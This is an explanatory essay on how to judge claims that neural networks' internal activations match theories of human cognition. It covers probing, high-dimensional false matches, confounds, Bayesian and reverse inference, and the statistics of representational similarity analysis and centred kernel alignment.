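# Judging claims that a neural network's internals match a theory of human cognition

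## What is being compared, and why false matches are easy to find

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculating units. Its designers choose the learning method but not what the network learns, so researchers have to study the finished network much as a biologist studies an animal. Many take their questions from neuroscience and psychology, and ask whether a vision network sorts images as the visual cortex does, whether a language model follows a story as a listener's brain does, or whether some part of a chatbot works like human working memory.

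Researchers often report that a neural network's internals match a theory of human cognition. These claims are hard to judge because the usual methods can produce a match even when the network and the mind have nothing relevant in common.

### Activations, layers and representations

Each unit in a network takes in a list of numbers, multiplies every one of them by a weight that training has set, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed curve. For inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ it computes

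$$a = \sigma(w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b),$$

where the $w$'s are the weights, $b$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is the curve. The result $a$ is the unit's activation for that input. A layer is a group of units that do this side by side. Its activations together form a vector, a list of numbers that fixes a point in space: a layer of 1,000 units gives a point in 1,000 dimensions, and a different input gives a different point. In transformers, the type of network behind Claude and ChatGPT, the layers also share a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe this "residual stream" as a channel that every layer reads from and adds to.

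In an invented layer of three units, the word "cat" produces the activations (0.9, 0.1, 0.0), "dog" produces (0.8, 0.2, 0.1) and "car" produces (0.0, 0.1, 0.9). These numbers alone are enough to tell the animals from the vehicle, so the layer has a representation of that difference. A representation is a pattern of activations that carries information about the input. With thousands of units, nobody can check this by eye, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a chosen property from the activations. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a cut-off. The weights define a direction in the activation space, and the probe sorts inputs by how far along that direction their activations lie.

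A successful probe shows that a network encodes some information, but not that the network uses it. Neuroscientists have faced the same problem with brains. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments on human vision in which researchers could read an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. Language models also encode grammatical properties that their training task never required.

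### How brain activity becomes data

No method can record a living brain's activity as completely as we can record a network's. Electrodes come closest. Fine electrodes inside the tissue pick up the firing of single neurons, and a sheet of electrodes on the brain's surface (electrocorticography, or ECoG) picks up the summed activity of many. Both require surgery. Electroencephalography (EEG) avoids surgery by placing the electrodes on the scalp, but spatial precision falls as the sensors move outward, according to *Deep learning approaches for neural decoding* (2020). All these electrical methods can sample hundreds or thousands of times a second.

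Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures, from outside the head, the magnetic fields that currents in neurons produce. It is about as fast as EEG but resolves detail only to roughly a centimetre. *Brain decoding* (2023) puts the resolution of the strongest functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanners at roughly a millimetre. fMRI measures blood oxygen, which rises and falls after neural activity, so its signal comes late. In *Scaling laws for decoding images from brain activity* (2025), researchers could best identify what a person was looking at about five seconds after the image appeared with fMRI, and well under half a second after it appeared with EEG or MEG. An fMRI scan of the whole brain also takes one to four seconds, according to *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment* (Oota, Chen and colleagues, 2023), and a listener can hear several words in that time.

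Researchers can read every value inside a network exactly, but their recordings of the brain are noisy and incomplete, and blur either location or timing. A network can therefore match a recording and still differ from the brain in everything the recording misses.

### Four routes to a claimed match

Some researchers compare geometry, using a method called representational similarity analysis. They show the same stimuli to people and to a network, measure the distance between every pair of stimuli in each system, and check whether the two sets of distances agree. In the invented layer above, "cat" and "dog" are 0.17 apart and "cat" and "car" are 1.27 apart, so a brain region that responds alike to cats and dogs but differently to cars would count as similar to the layer.

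Others fit a regression from the network's activations to brain recordings for some of the stimuli, then test how well it predicts the recordings for the rest. The result is often a single number, the brain score. The neuroscientist Toneva (2026) observes in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* that people often take a higher score as evidence of a more brain-like model.

A third group argues from behaviour that a network that makes the same choices and mistakes as people may arrive at them in the same way. The best-known recent case is Centaur, a language model further trained on participants' choices in psychology experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur predicts human behaviour very well but denies that this establishes human-like mechanisms. Its comparison with fMRI data gives a good reason to doubt the inference, since several other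 architectures also reached high similarity to the brain data, some without any training on the tasks.

The most direct way to make the comparison is to examine the network's internal parts. A researcher picks out a component or a pattern of activations and argues that it plays the role that a cognitive theory assigns to, say, memory or attention. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, a story in which a character, Maxi, does not know that someone has moved an object between two cupboards. If a researcher finds where the model encodes Maxi's belief and changes it from "blue" to "green", and the model then answers that Maxi will look in the green cupboard, the representation probably helps to produce the answer. The same work ranks such evidence as the strongest for a cognitive claim but finds it scarce, with behavioural evidence dominating for every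 capability it reviews. Hu and colleagues stress, however, that a researcher can show that a component matters without showing what it does.

### A thousand dimensions and a hundred stimuli

All of these routes except the argument from behaviour rely on activation vectors, which often have hundreds or thousands of entries, and spaces with that many dimensions behave counterintuitively.

Three dots on a sheet of paper, not in a row, can each be coloured red or blue, which gives eight possible colourings. For each one, some straight line puts all the red dots on one side and all the blue dots on the other. With four dots, such a line exists for 14 of the 16 colourings. A line on paper has only three adjustable numbers, two weights and an offset, and it starts to fail when there are more dots than adjustable numbers.

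Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out the general case. For $p$ points and a linear rule with $N$ adjustable weights, the number of two-way labellings that the rule can fit without error is

$$C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

The points must be in general position, which means that in any set of $N$ or fewer points, none is a weighted sum of the others. Orhan (2014) briefly sets out the proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, adding one point at a time. Any labelling that worked before still works with at least one label for the new point. It works with both labels if the dividing surface can pass through the new point, because a tiny shift then puts the point on either side. Forcing the surface through a point uses up one weight, so $C(p, N-1)$ of the old labellings work with both labels, which gives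 $C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1)$.

In a realistic case, a researcher shows a network 100 sentences and records 1,000 activations for each. The sum then includes every possible term and equals $2^{100}$, the number of possible labellings. So however the researcher labels the sentences, some direction in activation space separates the two labels perfectly. This is true whether the labels are "consciously accessible" and "not consciously accessible" or are assigned by coin flips. Elementary algebra gives the same result and a stronger one, because a system of 100 independent equations in 1,000 unknowns has a solution for any numbers on the right-hand side. A weighted sum of the activations can therefore exactly reproduce 100 brain measurements or 100 random numbers.

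The share of labellings that a linear rule can fit falls suddenly once there are enough stimuli. With 1,000 weights, the rule can fit exactly half of all labellings of 2,000 stimuli. For 2,200 stimuli, the formula gives only about one in 100,000, but few studies of cognition use thousands of stimuli.

False matches can be harder to find in real activations than in this worst case. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that general position usually fails when data concentrate on a low-dimensional structure, and that the number of labellings a rule can fit then depends on the dimensions the data actually span. If the activations for the 100 sentences all lay in a ten-dimensional slice of the space, a linear rule could fit hardly any of the possible labellings. But a little scatter outside the slice makes perfect fits possible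 again, although they need very large weights, so it would be unwise to rely on low dimensionality to prevent false matches.

The remedy is to test the rule on held-out data, which are stimuli the researcher uses only for testing, not for fitting. Cover's analysis also explains why this is necessary. With 100 sentences in 1,000 dimensions, for any labelling and any typical 101st sentence, there are two rules that both classify the first 100 perfectly but assign the new sentence to different groups. A perfect fit to the first 100 therefore doesn't determine how the next one will be classified. If a rule still does well on new sentences, its success provides information about the activations.

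Held-out tests reveal when a model has fitted coin-toss labels. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) trained probes with 1,024 weights to tell reasoning from memorisation in language models, and trained one on shuffled labels as a check. That probe scored 0.4875 on held-out examples, no better than guessing. This also holds for much more flexible systems. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) revisits a well-known 2017 experiment in which deep image-recognition networks learned random labels almost perfectly and then failed on the test images.

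The test stimuli must differ from the training stimuli in whatever the probe could otherwise memorise. If the same words appear in both the training and test data, for example, a probe can memorise a label for each word and score well on sentences it has never seen. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) examines whether an accurate probe reveals linguistic structure in the representation or has merely learned the task itself.

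A false match can also come from a confound, a property that varies along with the one of interest and could produce the match by itself. The usual held-out data cannot catch this error. Toneva describes language models that had only processed written text but could predict activity in brain regions that handle the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, and the models had information about word length. That relation also holds in new sentences, so the prediction passed the usual test. When Toneva's group located the models' information about word length and disrupted it, the models could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. Toneva adds that the group knew where to look because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. Most of the regions and functions that interest cognitive scientists are less well understood.

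### Apophenia

Statistics explains why false matches are there to find, but not why people believe them. Munafò, Nosek and colleagues (2017), in *A manifesto for reproducible science*, describe apophenia, the tendency to see patterns in random data, and warn that it does most harm when combined with the tendency to notice what one already expects. Their example is Vulcan, a nonexistent planet that astronomers became convinced they had seen because the theories of the day predicted it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws a warning for research on networks from a neuroscience study in which brain scans of a dead salmon seemed to show a response to photographs of people.

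False matches between networks and minds are easy to find partly because psychologists state many theories in loose terms. According to global workspace theory, an account of conscious thought, the brain broadcasts selected information to many specialised processes at once. In a transformer, every layer adds to the residual stream and every later layer can read from it. If "broadcast" means only that, every transformer does it, even one with random weights, and the match comes from the architecture rather than from anything the network learned. A narrower meaning might exclude most transformers. Until someone fixes the meaning, researchers can interpret the word to fit whatever they find.

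A language model may also resemble people because it learns from text that people wrote. People write about anger and fear in similar settings, put causes before effects and describe their own memory and attention at length. *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025) proposes a "reflection hypothesis", on which the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the structure of its training data. If that is right, some human-looking organisation inside a language model is almost inevitable. The similarity would be real, but it could come from the text alone, and would not show whether the model processes anything as a person does. The training data probably also includes psychology textbooks, so a model's fluent descriptions of its own working memory are weak evidence that it has one.

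Shared names also make false matches easy to find. In *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024) describe the weights in an ordinary weighted sum as performing "selective categorical attention", and the addition as "weighted epistemological fusion". The arithmetic is the same as in the formula for a single unit above. Pichat and colleagues warn against anthropomorphism and mean the terms as analogies that might suggest new questions, which is a fair use of them. But a reader who sees "attention" used for both a network and human psychology may count the shared word as a finding. *Position* (2026), a paper on misbehaving AI systems, similarly argues that the label "deception" can bring in assumptions about intent that the evidence does not support.

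### Why the comparison is still worth making

Despite these problems, networks have one great advantage over brains as objects of study. Researchers can record every activation in a network for every input, as often as needed and without noise. They can copy the network a thousand times and alter each copy in a single place. They can also train it again from a different random start to see which results hold up. Neuroscientists can't do any of this with a person. In Toneva's study, disrupting the word-length information exposed the false match, which was possible only because the model could be altered.

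Toneva proposes treating these models as neuroscientists treat mice or fruit flies, as complicated systems that nobody built to test a theory and that researchers must first study in their own right. Altering a model has pitfalls, as altering an animal's brain does. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, much as songbirds recover their song after some brain lesions. But researchers can measure the compensation and repeat the experiment.

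A network can be useful to psychology even if it does not work like a mind. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) describes a study in which researchers trained networks on 82.8 million moves by 1.2 million players of the board game four-in-a-row. The researchers used the networks to estimate how predictable human play is. They compared an established theory of how people plan their moves with this estimate and found that the theory failed in systematic ways they could not have seen in the raw data.

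## Stating the claim so that it can fail

A comparison between a network and a mind is informative only if it could have shown that the two differ, and "the model works like the brain" is too vague to allow that. It could mean only that the model's activations predict brain recordings better than chance, or it could mean that the model and the brain carry out the same computation. A result can refute the stronger claim without refuting the weaker one, so a researcher has to choose between them before testing either.

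### Four claims of increasing strength

The weakest claim is that the network's activations predict human data, such as brain recordings or reaction times. A usable version specifies the layer, the data and the score to beat, for example "layer 12 predicts held-out recordings from the auditory cortex better than word length does". This version fails if the layer does no better than word length. A confound does not refute the basic claim that activations predict the data. Toneva's text-only models did predict activity in the auditory cortex, even if only through word length.

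A claim about geometry is more demanding. It states that the network and the brain place the same stimuli close together and the same stimuli far apart. It fails if the two sets of distances agree no better than they do with the stimulus names shuffled. A regression can stretch some directions in activation space and give others no weight, so it may predict well even when the distances disagree. But if the straight-line distances match exactly, a linear regression can always predict one system from the other, because the two differ only by a shift, a rotation or a reflection.

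The next kind of claim is about role, that some component does the job the theory assigns to, say, working memory. Observation is no longer enough to test it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the experiments needed here with those of biologists who remove a gene to learn whether a mechanism depends on it. The claim fails if the model remembers just as well without the component and no other part has taken over. The claim is also weakened if disabling the component damages every ability equally, because the component may then support the model's processing in general rather than memory in particular.

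The strongest claim is that the network computes by the mechanism the theory proposes. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) starts from a test that the philosophers Kaplan and Craver proposed for models of the brain. The model's variables must correspond to parts of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables must correspond to causal relations between those parts. When the test is applied to a network, the claim fails if a step the theory requires has no counterpart in the network, or if changing one part does not affect the next as the theory predicts. Passing the test does not settle the claim, because several mechanisms can fit the same network.

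A network can predict very well even when this last claim is plainly false. Cao and Yamins cite networks that predict a protein's folded shape from its genetic sequence. Nobody thinks the layers of these networks correspond to the ribosome, the part of the cell that builds proteins. Another group trained a seven-layer network to reproduce the inputs and outputs of a detailed model of a single neuron. The network did well on held-out data, but its seven layers correspond to nothing in the cell.

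Some researchers do not intend a claim about mechanism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates explanations that describe what is in the network from "epistemic" ones, which make the network easier to understand and may use idealisations that correspond to nothing real. "The model has a working memory" could be either. A researcher who means it only as an aid to understanding should say so, because experiments on the model's parts cannot then refute it.

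### From a theory to a list of predictions

Suppose a researcher claims that a language model remembers lists as people do, and uses slot theory as the account of human memory. According to slot theory, working memory consists of a few separate slots that each hold one item. According to a rival theory, people spread one limited resource over all the items. The researcher can make a table of what each theory, in its simplest form, predicts about the model, with another column for what any well-trained language model would do anyway.

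| Prediction | Slot theory | Shared resource | Any well-trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can read the items from the activations | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall gets worse as the list grows | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A second item leaves the representation of the first as precise as before | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Past a fixed number of items, the activations hold no information about some items and precise information about the rest | Yes | No | No |

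The first two predictions could come true without giving slot theory much support. The prediction about a second item separates the two theories, but a transformer might pass that test because its architecture computes a separate vector for every word. Only the prediction of a fixed limit separates slot theory from everything else in the table. It is also the most likely to fail, because language models can repeat lists far longer than any person could.

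Brain researchers call the comparison of rival theories "forward inference", a term Henson (2006) used for distinguishing theories by qualitatively different patterns of brain activity. *Brain Imaging, Forward Inference, and Theories of Reasoning* describes the basic case. If two tasks use the same mental processes under one theory but differ in at least one process under another, different brain activity in the two tasks supports the second theory. Researchers can only use this method to rank the theories they compare, and both may be wrong.

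The table's last column guards against this by applying Morgan's Canon, a rule that animal psychologists have followed for more than a century. It forbids explaining an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a simpler one would do. Buckner, in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, recommends that AI researchers learn from this tradition but warns of the opposite error of judging a machine against an idealised human. Before a model's failure counts against the claim, someone should check that people pass the same test under the same conditions.

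### How much a match is worth

Bayes' theorem turns these considerations into numbers. If $C$ is the claim and $M$ is the match, then

$$P(C \mid M) = \frac{P(M \mid C)\,P(C)}{P(M \mid C)\,P(C) + P(M \mid \text{not } C)\,P(\text{not } C)}.$$

Suppose that 20 of 100 claims are true, and that a match appears with probability 0.9 if a claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. Then 18 of the true claims and 48 of the false ones produce a match. Only 18 of these 66 claims are true, so a match raises the probability that a claim is true from 20% to about 27%.

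If a match instead appears with probability 0.8 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, it turns up for 16 true claims and 8 false ones, and the probability that the claim is true rises to about 67%. This match is less likely than the first to appear when the claim is true, but it is much stronger evidence because it seldom appears when the claim is false. The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is 1.5 in the first case and 8 in the second.

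If the match does not appear, the probability that the claim is true drops from 20% to about 6% in the easy test and about 5% in the hard one. Failing an easy test therefore counts heavily against a claim, even though passing it adds little support.

Researchers often offer many weak matches in place of a strong one. Five matches, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a claim's probability from 20% to about 65%, but only if they are independent, meaning that one match does not make the others more likely when the claim is false. Matches with five brain regions are rarely independent when they come from the same model and the same stories. A single confound could produce all five, in which case they would be little more evidence than one match.

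### From activity to mental process

Pictures of fearful faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain. *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* points out that learning, surprise and attention activate it too. Amygdala activity alone therefore does not show that a person is looking at something frightening.

Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, examined this step from brain activity back to a mental process, known as reverse inference. He concluded that it is not deductively valid but can provide some information. The formula above shows how much, once the mental process replaces the claim and the activity replaces the match. If a region is active in 90% of the tasks that involve fear and 60% of those that don't, seeing it active raises a 20% probability of fear to the same 27%. The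 starting probability depends on the experiment, as *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes, and would be higher in a study built around frightening pictures.

Reverse inference has misled specialists. Many papers took activity in the anterior cingulate cortex as a sign of "cognitive conflict", until later work showed that mental or physical effort activates the same area without any conflict. *When fixing problems kills personal development*, which recounts this episode, also argues that some researchers drew too pessimistic a lesson from Poldrack, that every reverse inference is invalid. The objection is fair, because a region that is active with probability 0.8 when a process occurs and 0.1 when it doesn't would provide good evidence of that process, but such selective regions are rare.

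Researchers can make the same inference about networks. A researcher might find a pattern of activations that appears when a language model processes passages about fear, call it the fear pattern, and then conclude that fear is involved wherever it appears. But the pattern might respond to suspense, or to the style of horror stories. The researcher can check this more easily than Poldrack's colleagues could, by running the model on 100,000 passages that have nothing to do with fear and counting how often the pattern appears. The fraction of passages in which it appears directly estimates the probability of a false match. However, this only tests whether the pattern tracks fear as a topic. The more ambitious claim is usually that the model itself was in a state like fear, and nobody can sort passages by whether it was.

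### From a good match to a brain-like model

It is also a mistake to infer that a model is brain-like because it predicts brain activity, as a brain-like model would. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, identify this as the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Rain makes a street wet, but a street may also be wet because someone washed it.

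Guest and Martin illustrate the problem with two clocks that look the same from outside, one clockwork and one digital. Someone who inferred a shared mechanism from the shared display would conclude that the digital clock needs winding. They also cite a paper, written as a warning, in which neural activity in mice correlated with the price of cryptocurrency.

Their most damaging point is about how researchers treat failures. If matching human data implied that a model does what people do, a model that doesn't do what people do could not match the data. There are many cases where image-recognition networks don't do what people do. For example, a change to a photograph of a panda that no person would notice can make a network label it a gibbon. Researchers usually respond by changing the network's training or design, and seldom conclude that it was never a good model of human vision. A claim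 cannot fail if researchers count only its successes as evidence.

Buckner provides a partial defence. The networks have to pick from a fixed list of labels, and people given a similar forced choice about images that looked meaningless could guess the networks' labels with high accuracy. Some apparent failures may come from testing networks and people differently. But this is a reason to make the tests equal and decide in advance which failures will count, rather than to excuse failures one by one.

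A good match can still support a theory. Scientists constantly reason from successful predictions back to theories, and this is acceptable when they can show that the alternatives are unlikely to have produced the same result. Guest and Martin partly agree. They note that abduction, or inference to the best explanation, has the same logical form as the fallacy, but that it needs a selection of good explanations to choose from, which the field may not have yet.

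Estimating how likely a match would be if the claim were false takes a lot of work, because the claim could be false in many ways. Suppose that, if it is false, there is a 60% chance that the model and the listener merely track the same statistics of language, which would produce a match 90% of the time, and a 40% chance that they share nothing relevant, which would produce a match 15% of the time. The probability of a false match is then $0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.15 = 0.6$, as in the easy test above. To lower it to 0.1, the researcher has to find stimuli for which shared statistics would no longer produce a match. The sum should also include explanations that nobody has thought of, so a figure close to zero is rarely justified.

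### Whether similarity can support a claim about mechanism

Philosophers have debated this most fully for vision, focusing on deep convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filters across an image, layer after layer, and predict activity in the ventral stream, the series of brain areas that people and monkeys use to recognise objects. Cao and Yamins argue that such networks can be mechanistic models of the ventral stream. Grujičić (2024) disagrees in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*.

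Cao and Yamins add two conditions to Kaplan and Craver's test. The model must run, which means that it performs the task on new images from the raw pixels. It must also map onto a brain in the same way as one animal's brain maps onto another's. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so researchers approximate the response of neuron $i$ in a target monkey $T$ to an image $x$ by a weighted sum of the responses in the same area of a source monkey $S$:

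$$n_i^T(x) \approx \sum_j a_{ji}\, n_j^S(x).$$

A network layer may take the place of the source monkey, but it gets no more flexible a formula than a monkey would.

This standard is demanding. If another monkey predicts the target monkey better than a network does, the network is not yet an adequate model. The networks available when Cao and Yamins wrote had not met the standard. The best layer's predictions correlated at about 0.7 with neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the ventral stream, while monkeys predicted each other at about 0.8, a figure from unpublished work. Cao and Yamins acknowledge the shortfall but consider the match good enough to call the networks reasonable mechanistic models, particularly since early layers best match early brain areas and late layers best match late ones.

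Grujičić objects that the results of representational similarity analysis depend on how researchers measure distance. Correlation distance ignores the overall strength of a response, whereas Euclidean distance counts it. Choosing between them amounts to guessing what later brain areas read from the signal, and researchers seldom defend the guess. In a 2014 study of a face-selective brain region, Ramírez and colleagues tested whether each neuron prefers one view of a face or responds alike to mirror-image views. The data favoured a single preferred view when they used correlation distance, but the two hypotheses did equally well with Euclidean distance.

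A further objection applies whichever distance measure researchers choose. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while many of these networks rely heavily on texture. Yet the networks' geometry resembles that of the human inferior temporal cortex, possibly because objects with similar shapes tend to have similar textures. Kieval (2022), in *Mapping representational mechanisms with deep neural networks*, argued that similarity analysis can support mechanistic explanation indirectly, through causal patterns that the network and the brain share. Grujičić replies that similar geometry does not indicate a shared pattern if one system tracks texture and the other tracks shape.

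The argument about distance measures does limited damage to Cao and Yamins's case, because they rely mostly on linear prediction and use similarity analysis for only one of their comparisons. The argument about texture is more serious, because a regression can also succeed by using texture to predict neurons that respond to shape, as long as texture and shape are correlated in the test images. Cao and Yamins's conditions don't rule this out, since a network that relies on texture can run and can map linearly onto a monkey's brain for ordinary photographs. Grujičić has the stronger argument on this point, because similarity on ordinary images supports claims about prediction and geometry but is weak evidence for a shared mechanism.

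Grujičić also proposes a way to test whether a similarity measure is relevant to recognising objects. Researchers could record the mistakes that many different networks make on unusual images, such as silhouettes and drawings, and check whether networks that the measure rates as similar also make similar mistakes. If they don't, the measure probably tracks something that plays no part in recognition. A more decisive test would be to alter the population's activity directly and see whether recognition changes.

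## Comparing the geometry of representations

Individual units in a neural network have no counterparts among the voxels of a brain scan (the small cubes into which fMRI divides the brain), so they can't be compared one to one. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and two colleagues introduced in 2008, avoids this problem. It measures the distances between responses within each system and compares only those distances across systems, so it works whatever the systems' parts are.

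The idea came out of a philosophical dispute, which *Some pitfalls of measuring representational similarity using representational similarity analysis* recounts. Paul Churchland had proposed comparing two people's concepts by their positions in the space of brain activity. Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected that no two brains have the same neurons, so there is no common space. Laakso and Cottrell, who worked with neural networks, answered that one could compare each concept's position relative to the others. Fodor and Lepore were not satisfied. One person might represent a dog as small in size and medium in speed, and another as small in usefulness and medium in furriness. The positions would match even though the two people represented dogs differently. This is still the main objection to RSA.

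### From stimuli to a score

A researcher first chooses $n$ stimuli and records each system's response to every one of them as a vector. The next step is to compute the distance between each pair of responses $x_i$ and $x_j$. A common choice is the correlation distance,

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(x_i, x_j),$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two vectors. Another is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. The choice can change the result, as the face-cell example from Ramírez and colleagues showed.

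Noise in brain recordings makes distances too large. Even if a region responds identically to two pictures, random errors will separate the two measured patterns. If the researcher has shown every stimulus in two separate runs, the bias can be removed by multiplying the difference found in one run by the difference found in the other:

$$\hat d_{ij}^{\,2} = \big(x_i^{(1)} - x_j^{(1)}\big)\cdot\big(x_i^{(2)} - x_j^{(2)}\big).$$

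The errors in the two runs are independent and cancel on average. When the true distance is zero, the estimate scatters around zero and is sometimes negative.

The distances form a dissimilarity matrix, a square table with a row and a column for each stimulus. The table is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so everything it contains is in the $n(n-1)/2$ entries above the diagonal. The RSA score is the correlation between these entries in one system, $a_{ij}$, and the corresponding entries in the other, $b_{ij}$:

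$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)(b_{ij}-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_{i<j}(a_{ij}-\bar a)^2\,\sum_{i<j}(b_{ij}-\bar b)^2}}.$$

Many researchers replace the distances with their ranks first, so that only their order matters.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer separates animals from tools, and shows the network two of each. The researcher writes the second matrix by hand instead of taking it from a recording, entering 0 for two things of the same category and 1 for two things of different categories. This practice has its own risks. The network's distances in this example are invented.

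| Pair | Distance in the network | "Category" matrix |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 0.2 | 0 |
| hammer, saw | 0.3 | 0 |
| cat, hammer | 0.9 | 1 |
| cat, saw | 1.0 | 1 |
| dog, hammer | 0.8 | 1 |
| dog, saw | 0.9 | 1 |

The score is 0.98. A standard significance test for a correlation over six data points would give a p-value below 0.001, but that test assumes the points are independent. These six distances are not independent, because they come from only four responses and each response affects three of them.

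The proper test shuffles the stimulus names in one matrix, recomputes the score, and counts how often a shuffled score is at least as high as the real one. Four names can be ordered in 24 ways, but these produce only three different ways to pair the stimuli. The real pairing puts the animals together. The other two pair the cat with the hammer or the saw, and both score −0.49. The real score is the highest of the three, so $p = 1/3$. With two pairs of stimuli, $p$ cannot be lower than this, even if the data match the category matrix perfectly.

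Six stimuli can be divided into two groups of three in ten ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.1, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. Eight stimuli can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways, which lowers the minimum to about 0.03. A matrix without ties requires fewer stimuli, because every relabelling changes it. With four stimuli and a real brain recording, the smallest p-value is $1/24$, or about 0.04.

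### The diagonal

Analysts may carelessly correlate the whole tables, including the diagonals. This produces a false match because every stimulus is at distance zero from itself in both systems, so the zeros line up, well below all the other values.

The size of the error is easy to work out. Suppose that two systems have nothing in common, and that in each of them the off-diagonal distances have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$. A fraction $1/n$ of each table consists of zeros. The correlation between the full tables is then about

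$$r = \frac{1}{1 + n\,(s/\mu)^2}.$$

If the distances typically vary by 20% around their mean, two unrelated systems score about 0.76 with eight stimuli and 0.21 with 92. The error grows as the distances become more alike, as they tend to in spaces with many dimensions.

Even when the comparison includes the zeros on the diagonal, shuffling the names gives the right p-value, because the zeros stay there in every shuffle and inflate all the scores together. But the reported score is still too high, so any test that compares it with zero is wrong.

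### Centred kernel alignment

The main alternative to RSA is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which uses inner products in place of distances. The researcher subtracts from each unit its average activation over all the stimuli, then computes $k_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ for every pair of stimuli in one system and $l_{ij}$ in the same way for the other. In its usual linear form,

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}\,l_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} k_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} l_{ij}^2}}.$$

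CKA lies between 0 and 1. Rotating a system's activation space or enlarging it evenly doesn't change CKA, but stretching the space in one direction does. CKA is closely related to RSA. For straight-line distances, $d_{ij}^{\,2} = k_{ii} + k_{jj} - 2k_{ij}$, so the table of distances $d_{ij}$ and the table of similarities $k_{ij}$ can each be computed from the other.

The diagonal is meaningful in CKA because $k_{ii}$ measures how far the response to stimulus $i$ lies from the average response. But it can inflate the score when there are more units than stimuli. For two systems of $p$ unrelated random units each, tested on $n$ stimuli, the expected score is roughly $p/(p+n)$. With 100 stimuli and 1,000 units, two sets of pure noise would score about 0.91. Corrected versions of CKA remove this bias by leaving out the diagonal and adjusting the remaining entries. If a paper reports only a high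 uncorrected score, a useful comparison is the score that the same data give after shuffling.

### The noise ceiling

Even a perfect model would not score 1 against real brain data, because the recordings are noisy and people differ. The noise ceiling estimates the best score that any model could reach. Researchers usually give it as a range, computed from how well the people in the study agree with one another. Let $d_s$ be the list of distances for person $s$ out of $S$ people, rescaled so that everyone's has the same mean and spread. Then

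$$\text{lower} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} r\big(d_s, \bar d_{-s}\big), \qquad \text{upper} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s} r\big(d_s, \bar d\,\big),$$

where $\bar d$ is the average over everyone and $\bar d_{-s}$ is the average over everyone except person $s$. The upper bound is slightly too generous because each person's own noise is part of the average. No single matrix can beat it, since $\bar d$ is the matrix that correlates best with the whole group. The lower bound is slightly too strict because an average over a few other people is itself noisy.

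For ten people whose matrices correlate at 0.25 with each other, the noise ceiling runs from 0.43 to 0.57. A model that captured exactly what these people share would score 0.50. A score of 0.40 would be close to the best available here but poor in a study with a ceiling of 0.9, so an RSA score is hard to interpret without a noise ceiling.

### New people and new stimuli

Researchers usually want their result to hold for people and pictures that were not in the study. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt et al., 2023) develops a way to test this and shows that a common shortcut can fail badly.

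The shortcut is to compute each model's score separately for each person and test whether one model beats the other consistently across people. This accounts for variation among people but treats the stimuli as fixed. Schütt and colleagues constructed two models that matched the brain equally well over 1,000 stimuli, then simulated experiments that each used a small random selection of them. A test at the 5% level should find a significant difference between the models in only 5% of these experiments. When the test accounted only for variation among people, this error rate rose with the number of people, reaching 60% at 40 people. By chance, any small set of stimuli slightly favours one of the models. Adding people makes the estimate of this chance advantage more precise, until it becomes statistically significant.

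The remedy is to bootstrap over both people and stimuli. A bootstrap imitates repeating an experiment by drawing new samples from the data already collected. From 60 pictures, the researcher draws 60 at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The researcher does the same with the people, recomputes the scores, and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The spread of the scores indicates how much they would vary if the experiment were actually repeated. The diagonal error can recur here, because a picture drawn twice is at distance zero from its copy in both systems. Schütt and colleagues exclude these pairs, which are about one in $n$.

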